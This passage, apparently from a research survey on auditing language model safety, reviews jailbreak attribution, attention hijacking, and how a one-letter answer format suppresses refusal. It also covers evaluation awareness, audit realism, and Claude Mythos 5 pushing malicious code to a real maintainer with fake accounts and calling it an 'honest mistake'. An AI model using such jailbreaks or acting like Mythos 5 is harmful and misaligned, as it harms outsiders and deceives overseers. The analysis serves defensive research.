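A reply counts as a refusal in these results if its first word matches that of the original refusal. For about 10% of Llama's pairs, the refusal and the jailbroken reply already began with the same word, so the measure was useless for them. In one of these pairs, the jailbreak got the model to refuse and then answer anyway. Kumar and Ahuja also judged full replies for 50 Llama prompts, and LOCA again beat the older methods. But they judged those replies only after all 20 changes, so the figure of six is based on the first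 word alone.

LOCA worked about as well when it matched the request's tokens at random, which makes its explanations harder to interpret. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in the refused request carry similar safety information. If so, a patch may add a general signal of danger without reversing what the jailbreak did at that token. Patching from a harmless prompt would test this.

Their worked example is a jailbreak that told Llama it was in a "Developer Mode". To restore refusal, it was enough to strengthen a layer 11 feature that is active after harmful requests and weaken another that is active after requests for code. They conclude that the jailbreak made the request look partly like a harmless programming task. An auditor can test this without access to the model's internals by replacing the software wording with an equally permissive instruction that doesn't mention software.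 If the model still complies, the resemblance to programming was probably not the cause.

### Features that stay dormant

Recomputing the scores matters because some features become active only after others become inactive. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for sets of SAE features whose removal made the models comply with harmful requests, and found 110 such features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Of these, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma had zero activation on the prompts where they supposedly mattered.

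Removing a feature that is already at zero should do nothing. Yet when the researchers left these silent features out of the set they removed, the number of requests that Llama answered fell from about 600 to 372 out of 861, and Gemma's fell from about 280 to 103. They attribute the drop to the silent features switching on once the active ones were removed, and then supporting refusal in their place.

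A ranking made once, at the start, can't find a feature like this. Suppose that

refusal = A + B, where B = 2 − A if A is below 2, and 0 otherwise

At first A is 3 and B is 0, so refusal is 3. Based on A's gradient, removing A should lower refusal to 0. Removing B would not change its value, so B's attribution is zero whatever its gradient. But when A is removed, B rises to 2, so refusal falls only to 2. If the auditor recomputes the scores at this point, B has the highest score.

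An arrangement like this could explain why some conditions switch off refusal only when combined, because a context that suppressed A alone would leave most of the refusal in place.

The dormant features may not all be backups for refusal. In Llama, about 72% of them became active at the marker that opens the text. The model processes that marker before it reads the request, so its state there cannot depend on whether the request is harmful. Yeo and colleagues excluded this position from their own analysis because its activity is abnormally large and uninformative. The features may still affect refusal, since later tokens attend to the marker, but removing so many other features could also have disturbed the model more generally.

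The evidence is better for Gemma, where the dormant features became active on a wider range of tokens. When Prakash and colleagues forced these features on during harmless requests, Gemma called meditation "potentially harmful" and, at higher settings, refused to discuss it. Llama mostly produced broken sentences containing the word "no".

### How a familiar name can lead to an invented answer

Attribution has also helped explain a failure of honesty. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku raise or lower one another's activity. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and leads the model to say it doesn't know. Features that respond to well-known people and things inhibit this group. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael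 Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name.

The researchers confirmed this by changing the features directly. When they switched on the known-entity features for Michael Batkin, the model stopped declining and said that Batkin played chess.

This arrangement fails when the model recognizes a name but can't recall the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name seems to have been familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, so the model gave a plausible title even though it couldn't recall a real paper of his.

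*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) reports similar features in Gemma 2 models, so the mechanism is probably not unique to Claude. Auditors could test for it by mentioning an invented person several times in a prompt, without giving any useful facts, and then asking a question about that person. If the model invents answers more often than when the name appears once, familiarity alone is making it less honest.

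These attribution graphs describe a simplified copy of the model, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. The graphs also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they can't explain why a head attends to one part of a prompt rather than another.

### Does the added text draw attention away from the request?

Arditi and colleagues found that a meaningless suffix drew certain heads' attention away from a harmful request, but they studied only one suffix on one small model. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested the idea with more than 1,000 machine-optimised suffixes on Gemma-2-2B. They measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last token before the reply. The suffixes dominated this output, and in later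 layers the request contributed almost nothing. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the last few tokens before the reply, the jailbreaks consistently failed.

Gautam and colleagues expected to find the same thing with handwritten jailbreaks, which wrap a request in a role or a special mode. They tested four of these wrappers on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The wrappers drew attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Several other measures of attention also did not distinguish the two outcomes.

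These findings conflict less than they appear to. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe the extreme dominance as rare outside optimised suffixes, which in their comparison contributed over 1.5 times as much as other added text, including formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. The two groups also measured different things. Gautam and colleagues recorded how much the request's tokens attended to the wrapper. Those tokens can't attend to later ones. Also, a large share of attention has little effect if the head copies little from the tokens it attends to.

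A shift in attention can also be necessary for a jailbreak without being sufficient. Blocking the shift would then restore refusal, even though it also occurs in failed attempts. The best tests therefore intervene on attention. Kwon's experiment, which blocked attention to a supplied opening, worked on a safety-trained model too. The share of replies containing harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%, and to 3% when the block lasted for the whole reply. Blocking other attention left the share at 50%.

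The observational evidence is mixed. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that attention patterns did separate 42 successful attempts from 58 failed ones. But Gautam and colleagues' handwritten wrappers are closer than these attempts to the ordinary roles and instructions that auditors mostly want to find. Ranking such contexts by how much attention they attract would probably waste effort.

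Gautam and colleagues also sampled 100 replies to a single wrapped request and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states. In Llama and Gemma-3-12B, the classifiers could often predict which replies would comply. The states came from the first ten tokens of each reply, so the classifiers may partly have been detecting words the model had already written.

### Misleading labels and missing features

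An attribution score is only as informative as the feature's label. The labels were a poor guide in LOCA's analysis of the "Developer Mode" jailbreak in layer 3. The five changes that restored refusal involved features labelled as generic text, newsletters and website cookies, chemical companies (twice), and harmless questions. Strengthening the harmless-questions feature brought refusal back, which is the opposite of what its label suggests. Kumar and Ahuja say they probably misread that feature.

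Prakash and colleagues tested labels more systematically. They assigned Llama's features to categories of harm according to which prompts activated them, then asked three people to categorise the features from their labels and the examples that activated them most strongly. The two sets of categories agreed only 13% of the time. One reason may be that the examples come from general text, which may rarely contain the dangerous chat requests that some features respond to. Kumar and Ahuja found Llama's features easier to interpret than Gemma-2's, which they attribute to Llama's SAE being trained on data that included chats.

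The features also depend on the training run. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. An auditor who finds an important feature should therefore check whether a second SAE contains a similar one.

Sometimes the SAE has no feature for the cause, and the relevant information is in the error term. An auditor can also score that term by taking the dot product of the gradient with the change in the error. If the features' attributions add up to −1 and the error's is −2, most of the estimated effect lies in what the SAE doesn't capture, and the list of top features will be a poor explanation even if it looks sensible.

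Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train a second SAE on this leftover part. They first build a shared dictionary of features from four models, then use it to describe a fifth. For Qwen2.5-7B, the shared dictionary did not capture 73% of the variation in the model's states, compared with 31% to 41% for the four models it was built from. To test whether the leftover part held useful information, they planted hidden objectives in Qwen and Mistral, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert. The second SAE ranked the planted objective first in all six runs. On Mistral, neither an ordinary SAE nor a method that compares two models ranked it first.

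Promotion of a fictional dessert brand is easy for this method to find because none of the other models does it. The leftover part contains what is unusual about a model, which is not necessarily what is unsafe. Many models comply when someone supplies an agreeable opening, so the features behind that failure are probably already in the shared dictionary, and an auditor who searched only the leftover part would miss them.

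## A complete example, the instruction to answer with one letter

The single-letter instruction from the opening example is a good test of how well these methods work together, because Epifantsev and colleagues studied it both by editing prompts and by examining the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Their questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). To make an open-ended version, Epifantsev and colleagues removed the four lettered options and reworded 830 of the 3,668 questions so that they made sense without the options.

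They sampled ten replies to each open-ended question from Llama and eight from Qwen, and searched them for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". About 10% of Llama's replies were refusals, and about 1% of Qwen's. Llama refused some questions at least six times out of ten. When the prompt gave the options and told the model to output only a letter, Llama almost never refused even these questions. It also answered them correctly about as often as the questions it never refused, so it had the knowledge to answer the questions it refused in open-ended form.

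This contrast changes too many things at once to identify a cause. The multiple-choice prompt had a system prompt instructing the model to answer with a letter, while the open-ended prompt had one instructing it to answer accurately. The researchers also read whole replies to the open-ended questions but only the most likely next token for the multiple-choice ones.

### Which part of the prompt matters

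The next experiment kept the question, the four options and the closing cue "Answer:" in every prompt. The researchers then added nothing, a role sentence presenting the question as multiple-choice with one correct option, or the role sentence and the letter instruction together. These are the results for the 154 questions that Llama mostly refused when they were open-ended and answered correctly by letter:

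| Added text | Probability that the reply starts with "I" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 0.5 |
| Role sentence | 0.34 to 0.52 |
| Role sentence and letter instruction | about 0.05 |

Three different wordings gave similar results, and moving the added text between the system prompt and the user's message made no detectable difference. Qwen showed the same pattern. The letter instruction therefore accounts for most of the drop. However, the researchers never tested it without the role sentence, so the two might only work together.

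The measure is a bigger concern. The probabilities of all first tokens add up to 1, and the correct letter alone now had about 0.75, so an instruction to answer with a letter lowers the probability of "I" almost by definition. A model could also write "C" and then refuse. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option with the highest first-token probability with the answer the model wrote. On survey questions about public issues, the two disagreed up to 66% of the time for Llama-2-7B. But stricter format instructions also generally reduced refusals in the full replies, so the letter instruction probably has a real effect, though its size is uncertain.

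A bare letter also reveals much less than an explanation. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 14 models would give more substantial help, using 300 harmful how-to questions they wrote in Chinese and English, each with four harmful options. About 5% of replies gave concrete harmful reasoning or detail when the questions were open-ended, compared with just over 50% when the models had to choose an option and explain it.

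In Chen and colleagues' tests, removing the options while still asking for an answer and an explanation cut GPT-4o's harmful replies from 31.0% to 8.7%. But in the letter study, the options alone left the probability of "I" at about 0.5. One likely reason for the difference is that Chen and colleagues' options were all harmful plans that a model could elaborate on, whereas three of the four options in a WMDP question are wrong answers.

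The obvious explanation for both results is that the format gives the model no way to refuse. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a fifth option, "I refuse to answer". Harmful replies fell from 66.0% to 1.0% in Qwen3-Max and from 96.7% to 6.7% in DeepSeek-V3.2. In Llama-3.1-8B they fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%, and the model chose the new option 2% of the time. The lack of a refusal option is therefore a poor explanation for Llama's behaviour, which gives more reason to study that model's internals.

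### Reading a prediction at each layer

Epifantsev and colleagues used a method called the tuned lens to see which first token the model favoured at each layer. A model's final step turns the last layer's state into token probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, applies that step to an earlier layer. This often works badly because layers represent information differently. In some models, the logit lens mostly returns the token the model has just read.

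Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a translation step:

probabilities at layer L = final step (A × state at layer L + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. Training adjusts them to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities, without changing the model. Because the target is the model's output and not the correct answer, training does little to make the lens compute answers that the model would not give.

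In the letter study, the two formats looked very different:

| What the lens showed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal token builds up (open-ended) | layers 11 to 25 | layers 16 to 35 |
| Correct letter emerges (multiple-choice) | layers 15 to 18 | layers 22 to 25 |

When the model was told to answer with one letter, the refusal token stayed near zero at every layer, and the letter emerged in the same way whether or not the model refused the open-ended question. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that the model reaches a letter by a fast route before refusal, which builds up more slowly, can take effect.

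The layer numbers only partly support this. The letter takes fewer layers to emerge, but refusal normally starts building up first. In Llama, something prevented that build-up in layers 11 to 14, before the lens showed the model committing to a letter. The model may choose the letter slightly earlier than the lens can detect. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found that another model chose a letter a few layers before the largest rises in that letter's probability. Even so, the instruction may well weaken refusal directly, without any race between the two processes.

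The flat line for refusal is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Epifantsev and colleagues trained a separate lens for each format. The multiple-choice lens learned from prompts that almost always ended in a letter, so it could do well by giving "I" a low probability at every layer, even if the state still contained some sign of refusal. Training one lens on both formats would be a fairer comparison.

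### The refusal signal

In a separate measurement, Epifantsev and colleagues computed the refusal direction from refused and answered prompts in a different dataset, then measured its cosine similarity with Llama's state near the end of each question. At layer 11, the similarity for questions that Llama mostly refused was 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and 0.035 to 0.038 with options and the instruction to answer with one letter. It was about 0.03 for harmless prompts and about 0.34 for a reference set of harmful ones.

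This is good evidence that the format changes the model's state before it writes the letter. The model may still have noticed the hazard, since *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that harmfulness has its own direction, separate from the one for refusal. The score might also be low for any multiple-choice prompt. Harmless multiple-choice questions would be a useful control. If they scored well below 0.035, that would mean some of the refusal signal survived the change of format.

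In Qwen, the scores for both formats were close to zero. The researchers had only 67 refused questions to work with and call that result suggestive.

### Removing the heads that write the letter

To test for a cause, Epifantsev and colleagues looked for attention heads that push the model towards answering with a letter. They scored each head by its average direct contribution to the four letters:

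score = average over questions of (push towards A + push towards B + push towards C + push towards D)

They then removed the ten highest-scoring of Llama's 1,024 heads and tested the model on separate questions. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from about 0.008 to 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect.

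The odds of "I" rose more than sixfold, but from a very low starting point. If 0.5 is the level without the letter instruction, removing the heads reversed only about 9% of the drop the instruction caused. The correct letter was still by far the more likely opening.

Some or all of that rise could be a side effect of lowering the letters' probability. Suppose all the other tokens together had a probability of 2%, including 0.8% for "I". If removing the heads raised that total to 12.5% and left the proportions unchanged, "I" would rise to 5% even though the change wasn't specific to refusal. Comparing "I" with "The" and "To", the most common openings of Llama's other replies, would help settle this. If all three rose by the same factor, the heads would have no special connection to refusal.

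The heads also can't explain the earlier measurements, because they are in layers 24 to 31 and the refusal signal was already weak at layer 11. Later layers can't change earlier ones while the model is computing its first token. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that attention in a few middle layers determines the choice of letter, and a small number of heads then make that letter more probable. Epifantsev and colleagues' scoring method favours the heads that make the chosen letter more probable. Patching the middle layers, where the model chooses the letter, would be a better test of whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal.

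The result also did not extend to Qwen, where the letter was much harder to dislodge and refusal did not return. Nor did refusal return under a system prompt that forced a one-letter answer, which is a likely way for an operator to impose the format. The prompt experiment is therefore the strongest part of the study. The internal measurements show that the format changes the model's processing early on, but the cause is still unclear.

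### Neutral instructions and a refusal signal that moves

The letter instruction may be one example of a wider effect. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (2026) reports that adding neutral instructions to harmful requests can lower refusals in models of various types and sizes. In Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers restored refusals by adding vectors related to the instructions, but not to refusal, to the model's internal states. Adding a refusal vector computed from prompts without the instructions was not enough.

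The study also found evidence that neutral instructions shift the geometry of refusal. If the letter instruction does this too, Llama's scores at layer 11 may be low partly because Epifantsev and colleagues measured along the wrong direction, one computed from ordinary requests. An auditor could compute a new direction from prompts that all contain the letter instruction. The model would refuse almost none of these prompts, so the auditor would have to compare hazardous questions with harmless ones instead.

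Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found something similar with personas. Adding a direction for a compliant persona cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusals from 97% to 2%. Adding the refusal direction then restored only some refusals, while removing the persona direction returned them to their original level. That last result is not very surprising, because adding the persona direction was what had suppressed them. The neutral-instructions result is more informative because the inhibitor was ordinary text, but it comes from one small model.

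### What a multiple-choice safety score measures

A WMDP score mainly measures what a model knows. The format helps by suppressing refusals, which would otherwise make the model look less knowledgeable. But the score is weak evidence of whether the model would refuse the same question in a conversation. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists the multiple-choice WMDP result as dual-use knowledge and reports weapons refusals in a separate section.

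Other benchmarks use multiple-choice questions to measure safety itself, by checking whether the model picks the safe option. In *Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023), Baichuan2-7B gave safe replies to 97% of open-ended questions but passed only 20% of the multiple-choice versions. The multiple-choice test was stricter, because the model had to choose correctly every time the options were reordered. The model also did worse on multiple-choice science questions than on open-ended ones (65% compared with 82%), so part of the gap was general difficulty with the format.

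Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five newer models the same questions in both formats:

| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so some of each gap may come from the difference in scoring. The format can still change which model looks safer. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on multiple-choice questions (57% to 42%) but worse on open-ended ones (60% to 75%).

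Developers should therefore test a model in the formats that their product uses, though they may not always know what those formats are. Gringras also tested a system that splits each task among several calls to the model. The system left the answer options out of most of those calls, and the average safety score fell by 7.3 percentage points.

Training on the format can help where a product needs fixed answers. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones paired with answers. On 60 new harmful questions, the rate of harmful replies fell from 65% to zero, and the model refused none of 60 new harmless questions. An earlier attempt with only the harmful examples made the model refuse harmless multiple-choice questions as well.

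## When the model believes it is being tested

A model's behaviour can depend on a test's answer format, and also on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition test awareness or evaluation awareness. A model that suspects a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, and the audit will then miss inhibitors. It may instead behave worse if it thinks it is in a simulation where no real person can come to harm.

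A hidden inhibitor can be very hard to notice. Suppose an instruction raises a model's failure rate from 2% to 40% in real use, but in the audit the model recognises 95% of conversations as tests and never fails in those. The auditor will then measure a rise from 0.1% to 2%, and a set of thirty samples with the instruction will contain no failures more than half the time.

Current models could plausibly recognise a large share of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review its audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the model's internal states linked test awareness to a concrete choice it made, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. These figures don't show whether the choices became safer or riskier, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no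 estimate of the effect's direction or size.

### What the model thinks the test is for

The direction depends partly on what kind of test the model suspects. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, gave Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests and sampled 500 replies to each. They then sorted the replies by whether the model's written reasoning mentioned a test, and of what:

| Test mentioned in the reasoning | Share of replies | Refused |
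|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of ability, such as following instructions | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of safety, such as willingness to refuse | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

A model has a reason to show what it can do if it suspects a test of ability, and to refuse if it suspects a test of safety. But the request may explain some of the difference in replies, since one that looks more dangerous could make the model more likely both to suspect a safety test and to refuse. Comparing replies to the same prompt should remove much of this effect, and the gap between the two suspicions was still 32 points in that comparison (95% interval 20 to 42).

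To test for a cause, the researchers took replies whose reasoning had not mentioned a test, replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a sentence about being tested, and sampled 50 continuations. They compared 11 such sentences with a neutral one, "The user is testing me." Ten of the 11 shifted behaviour in the predicted direction. The main contrast, between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse, was 21.9 points. The paper reports in its results section that the safety sentences raised compliance, but in its discussion that they raised refusals. The discussion fits the rest of the data, so the results section probably has the two words swapped.

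This experiment compares one suspicion with another, so it can't show how the model would behave if it suspected nothing, which is what an auditor most wants to know. Removing the suspicion is harder than adding it. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut the reasoning off just before the sentence about a test and let the model continue, 66% of the continuations soon expressed the same kind of suspicion. Apparently, the prompt and the earlier reasoning had already led the model towards it.

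Some auditors try to suppress test awareness by steering the model, which means adding a vector to its internal states. In Qwen3-32B, this changed both how often the model suspected a test and which kind it suspected. Among replies that mentioned a test, the share mentioning only a test of ability fell from 29% to 19%, while the share mentioning only a test of safety fell from 44% to 38%. An auditor who reports that steering halved test awareness should therefore report each kind separately, because the kind that produces refusals may have hardly changed. The percentages may not carry over to other models, and the researchers chose these 55 requests because they provoked the most suspicion.

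### Measuring how realistic an audit is

Auditors can also make the test harder to recognise, which requires a way to measure realism. The simplest way is to count how often a model mentions a test, but this misses suspicions that the model doesn't write down. When Anthropic revised Petri's scenarios to reduce such mentions, it expected unspoken suspicion to fall too, though it had no concrete evidence of how much. Auditors can also ask a model to rate a transcript's realism, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently labelled some real coding sessions as tests.

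Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, use a comparison instead. A judge model reads an audit transcript alongside a transcript from real use and tries to pick out the audit. The researchers repeat this with many real transcripts and calculate

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks wrongly / all pairs

If the judge could not tell the two transcripts apart, the win rate would be about 50%. Forcing a choice also prevents a judge who finds everything suspicious from calling both transcripts tests.

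The researchers tested this on five reward-hacking scenarios, running ten audits of each. In these scenarios, the target model has to fix some code, but one of the tests is impossible to pass and the user has told the model not to change the tests. The average win rate was 4.6% when Petri's auditor agent invented the whole environment, and 32.8% when it could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The judge was still right about two thirds of the time, but this is a large improvement from using material that any developer already has.

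The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. That is mildly reassuring about the older, less realistic audits, but 50 audits per condition can detect only large effects. If the model cheated in about half of them, the true rate would have to change by about 28 percentage points for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that a model may change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain either that a situation is real or that it is a test. Audits with a win rate of 32.8% might not make the model that certain.

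Real materials help much less when the scenario itself looks like a test. In one audit, the target learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Using real materials alone left the win rate close to zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it only to 19.3%.

Some of this suspicion would remain even in a perfect audit, because models also mistake real conversations for tests. When Sonnet 4.5 compared real transcripts with one another, it rated those containing harmful requests the least realistic. A fair target for a harmful scenario is therefore the win rate of real harmful conversations, which may be well below 50%.

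Later work has the auditor revise each of its actions in response to criticism of their realism, so that more computing time can make the test more realistic. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the target inside a real coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with that product's own system prompt and tools. This gives better evidence about the product as people use it. But the auditor no longer controls the system prompt or the tools, so it can't easily search them for inhibitors. An auditor could look for candidate inhibitors in ordinary Petri and then check the best ones in *Petri Dish*.

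Chat audits have been harder to improve. Even when each message looks natural, a judge can still recognise that the conversation as a whole follows a contrived story.

### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was measuring how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. In each exercise, a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

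In the most serious run, the model failed to solve the exercise by permitted means and turned to a software project on GitHub, whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to manipulate AI coding assistants that might read the code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an outside developer warned that the code was malicious. The model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never accepted the change, and the institute found no real-world harm.

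Some of the exercises were also faulty because their instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In 7 of 10 runs with this fault, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route. An exercise with no permitted solution may itself inhibit caution, much as impossible tests lead agents to cheat.

The most obvious explanation for the GitHub attack is that the model thought the maintainer was fictional. It called the people it was targeting "personas". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it still treated the developers as part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute did not know in August how far the model believed this. Researchers can test the explanation, because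 if a false belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should stop it.

### Telling the model that the target is real

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) carried out this test for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When an agent's history grows too long for the model to process, the software replaces it with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary at the point just before the model submitted the malicious code, edited the summary, and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions.

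They first removed wording that misdescribed real people as simulated, for example by replacing "personas" with "people". They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that its apparent link to the exercise was a coincidence of names, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

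The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs (95% Wilson interval 87% to 100%), where continuing includes preparing a harmful action as well as attempting one. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", in which they repeated that the maintainers were real and told the model to leave them alone and undo what it had already done. The model still continued in 3 of 25 runs, or 12% (interval 4% to 30%).

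The prohibition had a very large effect even though the summary already contained the facts that made the attack wrong. It therefore seems unlikely that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked those facts.

To check whether the model believed the clarifications, the researchers gave it the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer instead of letting it continue. With about four clarifications, it answered more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With more clarifications, it gave that answer more often, but the attack rate stayed the same. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear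 only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so it depends somewhat on the question's wording.

A direct question prompts the model to consider harm, which it might not do while working on a task. In the runs where models attacked, their reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. An auditor could test whether inattention to harm is the problem by leaving the question and the model's answer in its context and letting the run continue. If the attacks stopped, a well-timed reminder might be a useful safeguard.

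The replay also starts with the attack under way, and the summary lists its next steps, so it can't show whether the same facts would have prevented the attack at the start. XenoSpectrum, summarising the investigations, reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. The earlier steps of the attack may be part of the reason the model continues. Researchers could check by replaying the run from a summary that omits the earlier steps but is otherwise unchanged.

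### The reasons the model gave

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons for thinking otherwise, many of them poor. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which the model took as a sign that the exercise's designers had planted it, though many human developers keep such a file. The model also argued that no genuine exercise would allow an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise, but this assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

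Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason and found more of them in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. Every invalid reason they observed supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also stated this view more often as the attack went on. Yet a judge model found that what Mythos 5 had seen since the restart pointed away from a link to the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and towards such a link in only one. The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in motivated reasoning, in which its goal of completing the task influences its conclusions about the target. On this account, the stated belief was partly a result of the attack plan as well as a reason for it.

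Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store of Python software. The prompt included a false statement that the model had no internet access. In July, Anthropic said that its models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated. It later regretted relying so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. When it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, they were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. Having a task to finish apparently changed how the model interpreted the same evidence. In edited replays, Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that the system was real was unambiguous.

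Beliefs can still matter a great deal in other models. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew to be real because it assumed the exercise covered that company. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the attack rate fell significantly.

Because of motivated reasoning, auditors should not dismiss an attack in a simulation just because the model's reasoning includes the claim that nothing is real. Mythos 5 produced the same reasoning when acting against real people. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic. They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's output includes a claim that it is in a simulation.

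### Why newer models attacked less

The institute also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the behaviour went beyond one incident. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not going through with it |
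|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zeros for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 probably have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might attack in an easier environment or if it were more capable. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the context length limit before they were due to end.

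Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, its two newest models at the time, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. There are two main explanations for the improvement. Anthropic thinks changes to its training may be responsible. Adding more alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of training, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed the least biased reasoning.

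The other explanation is that newer models are better at recognising safety tests. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models mentioned this much more often. The institute therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

Anthropic's simulation complicates this second explanation, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. As with Qwen3-32B, what the model suspects probably matters. A model has a reason to behave well if it suspects that researchers are watching for attacks on outsiders, but it could excuse an attack if it merely thinks the outsiders are fictional.

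### An experiment to separate the explanations

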